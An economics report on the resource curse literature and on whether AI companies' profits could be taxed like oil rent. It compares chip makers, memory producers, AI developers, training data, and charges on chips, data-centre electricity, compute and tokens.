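Three failures cannot show that resource money usually does harm. The modern debate began with a cross-country comparison by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner. In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1997), they measured exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of each country's GDP in 1970, then looked at growth over the next 20 years. One of their main regressions covers 71 countries and controls for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices.

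A country with resource exports 16 percentage points of GDP higher (one standard deviation) grew 0.62 to 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly, depending on the specification. Over 20 years, this would leave income 12% to 26% lower. Sachs and Warner favoured the economic explanation that resource wealth draws workers and capital out of manufacturing. Norway's fund avoids this danger by investing abroad.

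The main dispute is over measuring resource wealth by exports as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each export $2 billion of copper, but one has a GDP of $10 billion and the other $40 billion, so the shares are 20% and 5%. If the first is poor because a civil war destroyed its factories, the regression will partly attribute the effects of the war to copper. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that resource abundance, as opposed to dependence, goes with faster growth and better institutions, and argued that conflict and bad institutions cause the dependence. Sachs and Warner had controlled for growth in the 1960s to allow for earlier differences between countries, and their result did not change, but one decade of growth is a crude measure of those differences.

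Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), used Sachs and Warner's own data to argue that the effect depends on institutions. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running businesses and grabbing a share of resource income. Where courts are weak and officials corrupt, grabbing pays better, so a resource boom draws talent away from production. They tested this on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, using an index of institutional quality that runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings of the rule of law, bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts:

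effect of resource exports on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

At an institutional quality score of 0.5, extra resource exports worth 10% of GDP are associated with growth about 0.66 percentage points slower. The effect disappears at 0.93, a level that only 15 of the 87 countries reached, among them Norway, Australia, Canada and the United States. On this estimate, a country with average institutions would still grow more slowly. The estimate is open to the objection that growth also improves institutions. Mehlum and colleagues cite later work that tried to isolate the effect of institutions using historical and geographical differences between countries. Most of its tests supported their finding, but some results lost statistical significance in a smaller sample.

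Masi et al. (2024) similarly report that income from concentrated resources such as oil and minerals weakens a state's capacity to raise other taxes, except where political institutions constrain the executive.

### Democracy and corruption

Another version of the resource curse is that oil money keeps autocrats in power, because they can pay for services and soldiers without taxing anyone. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most of the evidence came from comparing countries that differ in many other ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether individual countries became less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. They found no such tendency, and in some tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

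Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2012) and argued that two centuries is too long a period to average over. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or raised its taxes, and Andersen and Ross find that oil wealth hinders transitions to democracy from about 1980 onwards. If they are right, the political harm began when governments started capturing more of the rent.

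Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems. In Brazil, federal transfers to municipalities jump when the population passes fixed thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives more money than a very similar town just below it. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) used random federal audits to compare such towns. Their sample covers 1,202 municipalities, according to IDP's *Constitutional Transfers from the Municipal Participation Fund*.

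A 10% increase in transfers raised the incidence of corruption by 4.7 percentage points on a broad measure and by 7.3 points on a measure limited to severe violations. The share of rival candidates with a college degree fell by 2.7 points, and the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

public services = mayor's competence × (budget − amount stolen)

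Voters see public services but not theft from the budget. If a mayor steals 10 from a budget of 100, services fall by 10%, and voters may conclude that the mayor is incompetent. If the budget is 200, the same theft reduces services by only 5%, which is easier to overlook. This argument doesn't depend on oil, so it could also apply to a government that received a large income from AI companies.

Auditors may find more violations in a larger budget even if officials are no more dishonest. Brollo and colleagues reply that their data are inconsistent with such mechanical explanations, and that voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds, as they had predicted from their model. Federal transfers may also be a poor guide to oil revenue, though Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that oil discoveries led Brazilian municipalities to spend more on public services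 with little or no improvement in their quality. However, Stephan Litschig found that larger payments under the federal transfer system in the 1980s increased spending on schools and raised literacy.

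## Who earns AI profits and how they differ from resource rent

Companies that make AI chips currently earn very large profits, while the two best-known companies that train AI models lose money. A state that wanted to tax AI as Norway taxes oil would first have to decide which of these companies, if any, has an asset that generates rent as an oil field does.

### Profits by layer

Users pay AI developers by subscription or per request. The developers rent or build data centres, whose owners buy processors from designers such as Nvidia. Nvidia has no factories, so it pays Taiwan's TSMC to make its processors. It also buys fast memory from producers such as South Korea's SK hynix.

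The table gives results for the third quarter of 2026 (Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October). Nvidia's figures come from the company itself, TSMC's from *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), SK hynix's from *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), and the two developers' from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Layer | Company | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Operating margin |
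|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | 46.7 | 27.4 | 59% |
| Chip design | Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
| Memory | SK hynix | 78.8 | 62.8 | 80% |
| AI developer | Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| AI developer | OpenAI | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% |

The three suppliers made about $168 billion in operating profit in one quarter. Some of it came from phones and ordinary computers, but AI demand drove the growth at all three.

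The two developers' figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes the shares it gives its staff, worth $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Including them, the loss was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% is also much better than the result in its full accounts. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

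OpenAI and Anthropic together brought in $27 billion, less than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. Other companies also earn money from AI, but the gap suggests that chip makers' profits depend heavily on what investors and cloud companies expect AI to earn later. Oil companies sell mainly to people who burn the oil, but chip makers' customers buy equipment in the hope of profiting from it, so chip sales could fall sharply if those hopes faded.

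The table leaves out data centres because their largest owners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, report AI as part of much wider cloud businesses. It also leaves out the firms that use AI, whose gains are spread across company accounts throughout the economy.

### Fixed factors and capital that only looks fixed

A state can tax income safely if whatever earns it would still exist after the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show this with an economy that has no workers. Its output Y comes from reproducible capital K, such as chips and buildings, and a fixed factor F, such as land, of which nobody can make more:

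Y = A × K^γ × F^(1 − γ)

Here A is productivity and γ is capital's share of income. The owners of F cannot supply less of it in response to a tax, so the tax moves money without reducing output. A tax on the normal return to K leads people to build less of it.

Suppose A is 1, γ is one half and F is 100, and investors need 10 a year from each 100 of capital to cover wear and a normal return. They will add capital until K reaches 2,500. Output is then 500, split equally between capital and the owners of the fixed factor.

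| | No tax | 40% tax on fixed factor | 40% tax on capital, first year | 40% tax on capital, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 900 |
| Output | 500 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

In the first year the two taxes seem equally harmless, because the capital already exists. As it wears out, investors replace only part of it, and both output and tax revenue fall. Korinek and Lockwood warn that a government can make the mistake of taxing reproducible capital heavily because its supply looks fixed in the short run.

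They extend the result to monopoly rents, and think that governments could tax any rent they managed to isolate at close to 100%. When a government cannot raise its consumption tax far enough, the best tax on fixed factors meets this condition:

Cov(u′(c), f) = 0

Here u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to a person who consumes c, and f is how much of the fixed factor that person owns. As long as the owners are richer than other people, the covariance is negative, and the government can do more good by taxing them more and sharing out the revenue. If officials cannot tell fixed factors from capital and must tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be for capital alone, because the part of the tax that falls on fixed factors does no damage.

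Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the fixed factors of an AI economy could include radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets. They add that even rare earths are fixed only in the short run, because exploration may find more. They treat compute as reproducible capital.

### Chips, memory and data centres

Memory is a good example of capital that looks fixed. SK hynix's operating margin was 16% in the third quarter of 2020, based on figures in Lee's *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit 1.2997 Trillion KRW... Up 175% YoY*. Five years later it was 47%, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025), and it has since reached 80%. The company expects shortages to last until 2030 because the technology is getting harder and plants take years to build. *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026)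 reports that it also plans to invest much more next year.

SK hynix's costs in the quarter were about 21 trillion won. If a 16% margin were enough to keep the company investing, it would have needed revenue of about 25 trillion won. It took in 105 trillion, so scarcity accounted for roughly 79 trillion won, or $60 billion. But memory producers lose money during gluts and need good years to make up for bad ones. Part of the 79 trillion is therefore quasi-rent, and one quarter's accounts cannot show how much.

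Competition from new plants should eventually erode much of the remaining memory profit. SK hynix has delayed this by signing long-term agreements with 14 large customers. The agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and keep prices within an agreed range. A heavy permanent tax on memory profits would raise a lot of revenue at first, but it could lead companies to build fewer plants, which would prolong the shortage.

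TSMC has to keep spending to stay ahead. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明* (三立新聞網). That is more than $15 billion a quarter, over half of its latest quarterly operating profit. New technology also earns less at first. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes a fall in the company's gross margin to growing output of its most advanced chips. TSMC's profits probably combine quasi-rent on earlier plants with rent from having few rivals able to make the same chips.

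Nvidia probably earns the most rent. Of every $100 in sales, about $25 covers product costs and $8 covers operating expenses, including research, leaving $67 in operating profit. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter, so it evidently did not need all of its profit for new investment. However, its current research spending understates what the business cost to build, because earlier shareholders paid for years of work on chips and software before anyone knew how large the AI market would be. The margin may also shrink as rivals improve and customers such as Google design more of their own chips.

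Data centres are the most ordinary capital in the AI supply chain. Many companies can build one and order the same chips, so competition should keep profits close to a normal return. But where the grid is full, the owner of a site with a large power connection can charge extra for the location, much as Ricardo's landlord could for his best land. This advantage may disappear once utilities build new lines and power stations.

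### AI developers

OpenAI's existing models could be profitable even though the company is losing money. Accounting rules require companies to record most research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so OpenAI deducts the cost of developing its next model from the income from its current ones. Under a cash-flow tax, an oil company developing a second field would likewise deduct that spending from the income from its first.

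Investors expect large profits later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock market debut. If investors require a 10% return, a company worth $1.25 trillion would have to make a steady profit of $125 billion a year to justify its price. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in September.

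If those profits arrive, much of them may still be quasi-rent. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a new model, and each has an even chance of winning the market. A year later, the winner earns $23 billion after running costs and the loser earns nothing. The winner's accounts show a profit of $13 billion. But at a required return of 10%, the two developers together needed to earn $22 billion, so only $1 billion of that profit is rent. Boadway and Keen describe an extreme case of oil exploration in which companies keep entering until the expected rent is zero. That case may describe AI developers better than it describes oil companies.

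Falling prices also limit what a developer can earn from any one model. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports a claim by the writer Dave Friedman that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $2 today would cost one cent in a year. The figure makes sense only for a fixed level of capability, because a company's newest model may cost as much as the one it replaces. OpenAI's recent growth came partly from what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts".

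Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Once such a model can do a task well, a developer can charge little more for that task than the cost of the computing. If the free model arrives six months after the paid one, the developer has about six months to recover the cost of training. The high prices it charges during those months work rather like a short patent, and taxing away the resulting profit could discourage development of the next model.

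Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give reasons to expect more lasting profits. Training a leading model is so expensive that a handful of companies dominate the market, and a developer can copy a successful model almost instantly onto any available hardware. They think the industry is deliberately keeping prices low for now to grow. Korinek and Lockwood likewise expect concentration to produce substantial rents, citing work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra.

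Strong competition and a fight for future dominance would both produce low prices and losses today, so it is impossible to tell from AI companies' current financial results which is happening. Their future ability to raise prices depends heavily on how far open-weight models stay behind. If those models keep catching up within months, even a company with few direct rivals will have little room to raise the price of anything but its newest model.

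Economists also disagree about which layer would profit most if AI did nearly all work. Growiec and colleagues argue that computing hardware and robots would be the scarcest input and would eventually receive almost all income. In Wossnig's model, robots earn only a competitive return, and the lasting surplus is a rent on AI intellectual property. Wossnig assumes the size of this rent rather than deriving it. It is about an eighth of the economy's output in his main results, and he thinks it could grow to a quarter or more. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave monopoly power out of their model. Even if hardware received most income, a large part would be a normal return, because companies can build more hardware.

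### Gains that users keep

Businesses that use AI have gained less from it so far. Growiec and colleagues describe the wider economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, probably because firms need time to reorganise their work. Larger gains may not lead to larger profits. If one law firm uses AI to cut the cost of a contract from $1,000 to $600, it can keep the $400. When its competitors do the same, competition will push the price down and clients will receive most of the saving.

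Developers face the same pressure. Suppose an AI system does a task that is worth $50 to the customer and costs $2 to supply.

| Price | Developer's profit | Customer's gain | 40% tax on the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $38 | $10 | $15.20 |
| $3 | $1 | $47 | $0.40 |

The total gain is $48 in both cases. At the lower price, $47 of it is consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. No company records that $47 as income, so a profits tax cannot capture it. The public already receives this benefit, but people share in it according to how much they use AI, and someone who has lost a job to AI may get very little.

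Oil that is cheap to produce benefits buyers much less than an AI model that is cheap to run. The cheapest oil fields cannot supply the whole world, so their owners keep the cost advantage as rent. A developer with a cheaper model can expand until it runs out of chips. This helps explain why so much of the profit from AI currently goes to chip makers, who cannot increase output as fast as developers can.

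### How closely AI resembles an oil field

Senator Bernie Sanders has defended a proposed public AI fund by pointing to the funds in Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies, unlike the industries behind those funds, reinvest their profits and pay very little in dividends. This describes developers better than chip makers, since SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026. The more important differences concern the resource itself.

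A state usually owns its oil before anyone drills, and a royalty is partly the price it charges for that oil. No AI layer uses up public property like this, though data centres come closest because they need land, water and power connections that public bodies often control. Governments can tax AI profits without owning anything, just as they tax other private wealth. But ownership lets Norway decide who may open an oil field and take a share of it at the start, and no government has an equivalent power over the training of models.

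An oil field also stays where it is, however high the tax. Chip plants are the nearest equivalent in AI because they are enormous and take years to build, but TSMC is already building some new ones outside Taiwan. Intellectual property moves much more easily. Wossnig models a country like Britain that buys AI from a foreign owner. In that model, the rent leaves the country as a licence fee that ordinary company tax largely misses. The United States is in a stronger position to tax the rent because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there.

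AI has no real counterpart to the depletion of oil and minerals. A state that spends its oil income is running down an asset, whereas AI companies can replace worn-out chips and copy a model without limit. The rare earths in computing hardware come closest to a depletable resource, but they are only a small part of AI companies' costs. A government might still want to save AI revenue, because competition could end an AI boom, as depletion can end an oil boom.

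Memory comes closest to having a public market price. Many ordinary memory chips are interchangeable, and traders quote prices for them, so officials could use those quotes to check the price of a sale between two parts of one company. This is harder for the advanced memory in AI processors, which producers sell under negotiated contracts. Developers publish price lists, but each decides how to divide text into tokens, so a million tokens from one company may not represent the same amount of work as a million from another.

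Costs are easiest to check in data centres, because their owners buy most of their chips, buildings and electricity from other companies. Developers spend heavily on research staff and failed experiments, and outsiders cannot easily judge what these should have cost. Profit also depends on which expenses are counted. Anthropic's quarterly margin was 15% excluding about $3.1 billion of expenses and −3% including them.

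The greatest difference is that oil has value before any investor arrives. Norway's petroleum was under the sea before any company drilled for it, so a state can sell the right to extract it. Investors and engineers had to create most of what now earns money in AI, so no government in 2010 could have auctioned a concession for Nvidia's future profits. A site with a good power connection has some value in advance, but it accounts for little of the profit in the table. The best candidate for a pre-existing resource is the writing, art and code that developers use to train models.

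### Training data as a common resource

In Bloomberg Tax's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* (2024), the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argues that human knowledge belongs to everyone and that AI companies extract it as others extract oil. He points out that Microsoft did not use Stephen King's collected works to write Windows, but AI models would be of little use without other people's work. He therefore thinks AI companies owe society more than ordinary company tax, and would put the extra money into a national wealth fund.

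Leahey proposes to tax a model's parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, as Alaska taxes barrels of oil. The rate would start at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter, which he expects to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. But at a millionth of a penny, a model with two trillion parameters would owe $20,000, and raising $20 million would take a rate a thousand times higher. Parameters are also a poor measure of how much knowledge a company has used, since a developer can train a small model on more text than a large one.

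Bloomberg Tax's article describes each barrel of oil extracted as one less for future generations. Data is different because a second developer can train on the same books as the first, and people can still read them. This does not rule out a charge, since governments auction radio spectrum, which is not used up either. But they can auction spectrum because two broadcasters cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interference, whereas any number of developers can use the same book.

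Training data also differs from oil in who owns it. The guaranteed income of Alaska's fund comes mainly from royalties, which the state receives as the owner of the land, rather than from a tax on oil extraction, as Leahey writes. Training data has millions of owners in many countries. If a developer owes money for using a novel, the novelist has a stronger claim to it than the US Treasury does. If the debt is to humanity as a whole, a fund that pays only Americans leaves out most of the people whose work went into the models.

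The data's contribution is also hard to price. Removing one book from the training data would leave the model almost exactly as good, so the book seems to be worth nearly nothing. Yet the text as a whole seems to account for the model's entire value, since there would be no model without it, and the same is true of the chips. Economists have ways of dividing a joint product among its inputs, but different methods would give authors very different shares.

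Training data might not earn rent even if everyone accepted that it was a common resource. In Ricardo's example, nobody pays for the best land while it is plentiful. If every developer can train on the same public text for free, that text gives none of them an advantage, and competition passes its value on to users. A dataset that rivals cannot copy gives its owner an advantage, which is why Korinek and Lockwood include unique datasets among their possible fixed factors. But the most likely examples are private records, such as a developer's logs of how people use its models, not the shared stock of books, art and code that Leahey wants to tax.

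## Charges on chips, data centres and tokens

A tax office can count chips, kilowatt-hours and tokens even if it cannot judge a developer's research costs. Charges on such quantities work like royalties. The United States already charges 25% on certain AI chips bound for China, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Economists and politicians have also proposed charges on computing power and on the text that AI models produce.

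### The American charge on chips for China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. Nvidia may never have paid anything under the agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief told investors that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia's top lawyer has since told Congress that he informed the government the company would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the charge, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026).

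In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the sales. The rate came out of private bargaining. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25% (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

The US Constitution forbids any tax on exports, and the law on export controls forbids fees in connection with licence applications, so the government collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but a rule of January 2026 requires a US laboratory to test them before they go to China, and the tariff falls due when they arrive for the test. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips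 for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund of import duty that companies can often claim when they re-export goods.

This route is legally doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the president may use such tariffs to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, but these chips enter the country only because the government insists on testing them there. Defenders can reply that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, and that in 1976 the Supreme Court allowed licence fees under the same law.

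The constitutional ban may also cover charges that a government does not call export taxes. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance policies for exports. But it upheld a tax on the net income of a company that mainly exported, because the tax applied to all companies alike. A general tax on AI profits would therefore avoid this obstacle.

Little information is available on how much the tariff has raised. *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the president, cites customs statistics showing $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips by early November 2026. At a 25% rate, that implies imports worth about $3.8 billion. Taylor attributes between $600 million and $820 million of the tariffs to Nvidia, and could find no official account of how the government valued the chips or where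 the money went.

The valuation matters because a tariff applies to the value declared at the border, which may be lower than what the Chinese customer pays. If a chip enters the United States at $12,000 and sells in China for $20,000, a 25% tariff comes to $3,000, or 15% of the final price. Australia has the same difficulty with offshore gas, which it taxes before anyone has sold it.

Nvidia can probably afford the charge. The company as a whole makes about $67 in operating profit on each $100 of sales. If chips for China earn the same margin and Nvidia cannot raise its prices, a charge of 25% of revenue takes $25 of that $67. The 50% that Trump first requested would have left $17. A rival that made only $20 on each $100 of sales would lose money at 25%, just as a royalty can make a low-profit mine unprofitable.

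The revenue may already have stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its total sales, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but China has restricted imports to reduce its companies' dependence on American technology. In November around 600,000 H200 chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

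The United States can charge for chips from a Taiwanese factory because its export controls cover foreign goods with enough American content. This makes an export licence valuable for the same reason as a Norwegian salmon licence. But the state restricts these sales for security reasons, and earning 25% on each chip gives it a reason to approve more of them. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 2025 deal on these grounds. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips.

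Private negotiation also leaves more room for suspicion of capture than a published rate or an open auction would. Taylor reports that Nvidia added $20 million to its donation for the president's new ballroom about five weeks before the H200 approval. Senator Richard Blumenthal says the sequence looks like payment for a favour. Nvidia calls the gift purely charitable, and Huang testified that the two were unrelated.

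### Taxing the electricity that data centres use

According to Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Virginia's tax appears to be the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Electricity use is simple to measure because utilities already meter it, but separating AI from other computing is much harder. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI use if a developer later trains a model on data from those searches.

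A tax on all data-centre electricity avoids that question, but the amount owed doesn't depend on how much the computing earns. Suppose two data centres each draw 100 megawatts around the clock, or 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. One runs AI models and brings in $1 billion a year, and the other stores company records and brings in $200 million. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost each centre $8.8 million, which is under 1% of the AI centre's revenue and over 4% of the storage centre's. To collect a tenth of the AI centre's revenue, the state would have to charge 11.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would take half of the storage centre's revenue.

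A tax in a single state also gives companies a reason to build their next data centre in another state, and Faivre and Cen warn that they might go abroad. Owners cannot move existing centres, so at first they would bear most of the tax, which would fall largely on quasi-rent. If many states adopted the same tax, owners could pass it on to AI developers and eventually to users.

Faivre and Cen justify such taxes mainly by the harm data centres do to other people. New data centres can force a utility to expand the grid, and if they use less power than expected, households may have to cover part of the cost. Ohio has dealt with this through electricity pricing. For up to 12 years, large data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 still pays for 85.

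Charges like Ohio's make companies pay costs they would otherwise impose on their neighbours. These charges are worth having even if AI earns no rent, but a state that spends the money on power lines cannot also put it into a public fund.

### Taxes on owning and using compute

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A government could tax companies each year on the chips they own, or charge them for each hour the chips run.

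Suppose an AI chip has to earn $7,000 a year, after electricity costs, to cover its wear and a normal return. A yearly charge of $1,000 raises that to $8,000. During a shortage the chip might earn $12,000, so the charge would take part of the surplus and companies would keep buying. Once new factories brought earnings down to $7,000, companies would stop buying until a shortage of computing pushed earnings back up to $8,000. From then on, users would pay the charge through higher prices.

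While the shortage lasted, chip makers might bear the charge. If every large country taxed chip ownership, buyers would offer less for each chip, and Nvidia would have to accept lower prices because it had nowhere else to sell. If only one country did so, Nvidia could sell elsewhere at the old price. The country with the tax would get fewer chips, and developers could train models abroad and copy them back. The American exemption for domestic data centres avoids this problem, but it leaves out most of the chips that would produce revenue.

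Officials can count chips more easily than they can compare their performance. A tax on every processor would cover those in phones and cars, so the law would need a performance threshold, and manufacturers could design chips to fall below it. Nvidia has already developed weaker chips for China to comply with export controls. A charge per hour of use has a similar weakness, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. Companies that run their own chips would also have to report their use, since they receive no bill that an auditor could check.

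### Why Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use

Korinek and Lockwood classify AI taxes by how far the technology has displaced people. The table condenses their list.

| Stage | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Public funds, profit-sharing pledges, wider ownership of AI companies |
| AI has displaced most human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces | Taxes on consumption, including final use of tokens, digital services and robot services |
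| Autonomous AI systems produce most value and use a growing share of it themselves | Taxes on AI capital, including compute and robots |

A tax on compute discourages investment, like any tax on reproducible capital, whereas a tax on final consumption does not change which tools a business chooses. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore start by taxing tokens only when people buy them for their own use, and leave compute taxes for the last stage.

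Suppose a law firm can draft a contract with $100 of AI tokens or with $105 of other software and staff time. A 10% tax on tokens raises their cost to $110, so the firm switches to the other method. The country spends $5 more to produce the same contract, and the government collects no token tax. Under a 10% value-added tax, the firm pays $10 of tax on its tokens but subtracts it from the tax it owes on its own sales, so AI remains the cheaper method. A private customer has nothing to subtract the tax from and pays it in full.

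Some economists would welcome the firm's switch to human staff. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that taxing labour-replacing technology can steer companies towards inventions that make workers more productive. This can be worth some lost efficiency if governments find it costly to compensate the losers in other ways. But such steering no longer works once AI has made most labour nearly worthless.

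Taxes on compute become important in the last stage because AI systems might then use most resources for purposes that consumption taxes don't cover. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. On capital worth $1 trillion, that would be $40 billion a year.

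Another advantage of taxing only final use is that developers cannot avoid the tax by moving a data centre. A government can tax a subscription where the customer lives, as many countries already do with foreign digital services. But such a tax collects little of the rent. Where developers compete closely, they will pass most of the tax on to users through higher prices. The tax also exempts everything developers sell to businesses.

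### A fixed charge per token

Oil-producing states often have to raise fixed charges per barrel because inflation erodes them. A fixed charge per token would have the opposite problem, taking a growing share of the price, because token prices have been falling fast. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens, which cost $6 to supply, for $10, and the government charges a fixed 50 cents. The table compares this charge with one of 5% of revenue as price and cost fall together.

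| Price per million tokens | Profit before any charge | Profit after 50 cents per million | Profit after 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $4.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| $1.00 | $0.40 | −$0.10 | $0.35 |
| $0.10 | $0.04 | −$0.46 | $0.035 |

The two charges are identical at the first price. After a tenfold fall, the fixed charge takes half the price, which is more than the developer's profit, so the developer must raise its price or stop selling. If prices for a given level of capability fell 200-fold a year, as Dave Friedman claims, a tenfold fall would take about five months. A legislature could not revise the rate that often, and adjusting the charge for general inflation would raise it while the developer's prices were falling.

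The same problem arises between products sold at the same time. The 50-cent charge would add 5% to the price of an advanced model at $10 and 50% to the price of a simple one at $1, so it would fall hardest on the cheapest services. A charge set as a share of revenue would take the same percentage from both and need no revision as prices fall, but it would still ignore costs. If tokens that sold for $1 cost 97 cents to supply, a 5% charge would turn a three-cent profit into a two-cent loss.

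Developers define their own tokens, so one could also halve its tax bill by making each token cover twice as much text. Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the law would have to specify whether those tokens count. Taxing commercial tokens would encourage large users to run open-weight models on their own computers. They would then buy no tokens, and the tax office would have no sales record to check.

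### Land, grid connections and power

Suitable sites, connections to crowded grids and cheap power are the inputs most like a mineral deposit, because a state can often set a price for them before a company invests.

Suppose a public body owns a site with a 100-megawatt connection, and three companies want it. They expect to gain $50 million, $80 million and $120 million in present value compared with using their next-best sites. In an open auction, the second-highest bidder drops out at $80 million, so the winner pays slightly more than that and keeps nearly $40 million. If the public body instead provides the site to the first applicant at cost, that company keeps its whole gain. Users pay about the same for AI either way, because rent does not set the price.

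The auction captures only the advantage of the site. The winner may expect to make billions from the models it runs there, but it could run them elsewhere, so it will not bid more than $120 million. A state that profits from scarce connections also has a reason to delay new power lines, and the delay could cost the public more than the auction raised.

A lease spreads the payments out. About $9.4 million a year for 20 years is worth the same as $80 million upfront to a company that requires a 10% return. The state receives the money later, which may be a good thing given how quickly Alaska spent the proceeds of its 1969 auction, but it takes on the risk that the company will fail. A lease also needs clear renewal terms, or companies will bid less because they fear the state will demand much of their quasi-rent at renewal.

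Speculators may bid for connections to resell them. The state could require the winner to start building by a fixed date or, as Ohio does, to pay for most of the reserved capacity whether or not it is used.

Power is easier to price where it trades on an exchange, as Norway's hydropower tax shows. A public utility that sells power to a 100-megawatt data centre at four cents per kilowatt-hour below the market price gives up $35 million a year, four times what a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the same electricity would raise. States also give data centres tax breaks, which Ohio and Utah have moved to limit. Ending either kind of discount could raise more than a new charge would, without requiring a new system of measurement.

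### Comparing the charges

The table sets out how companies could avoid each charge and who would probably pay it once they had had time to adjust.

| Charge | What officials measure | How companies could avoid it | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tariff on chips for China | Declared value at customs | Make the chips in America, declare a lower value | Nvidia or its Chinese customers |
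| Data-centre electricity tax | Utility meters | Build elsewhere | AI users and other customers of data centres |
| Tax on owning compute | Chips above a performance threshold | Install chips abroad, design chips below the threshold | AI users |
| Fixed charge per token | Developers' sales records | Redefine tokens, run open-weight models privately | AI users, especially of cheap models |
| Auction or lease of a site | The winning bid | Choose another site | The winning bidder, out of the site's advantage |

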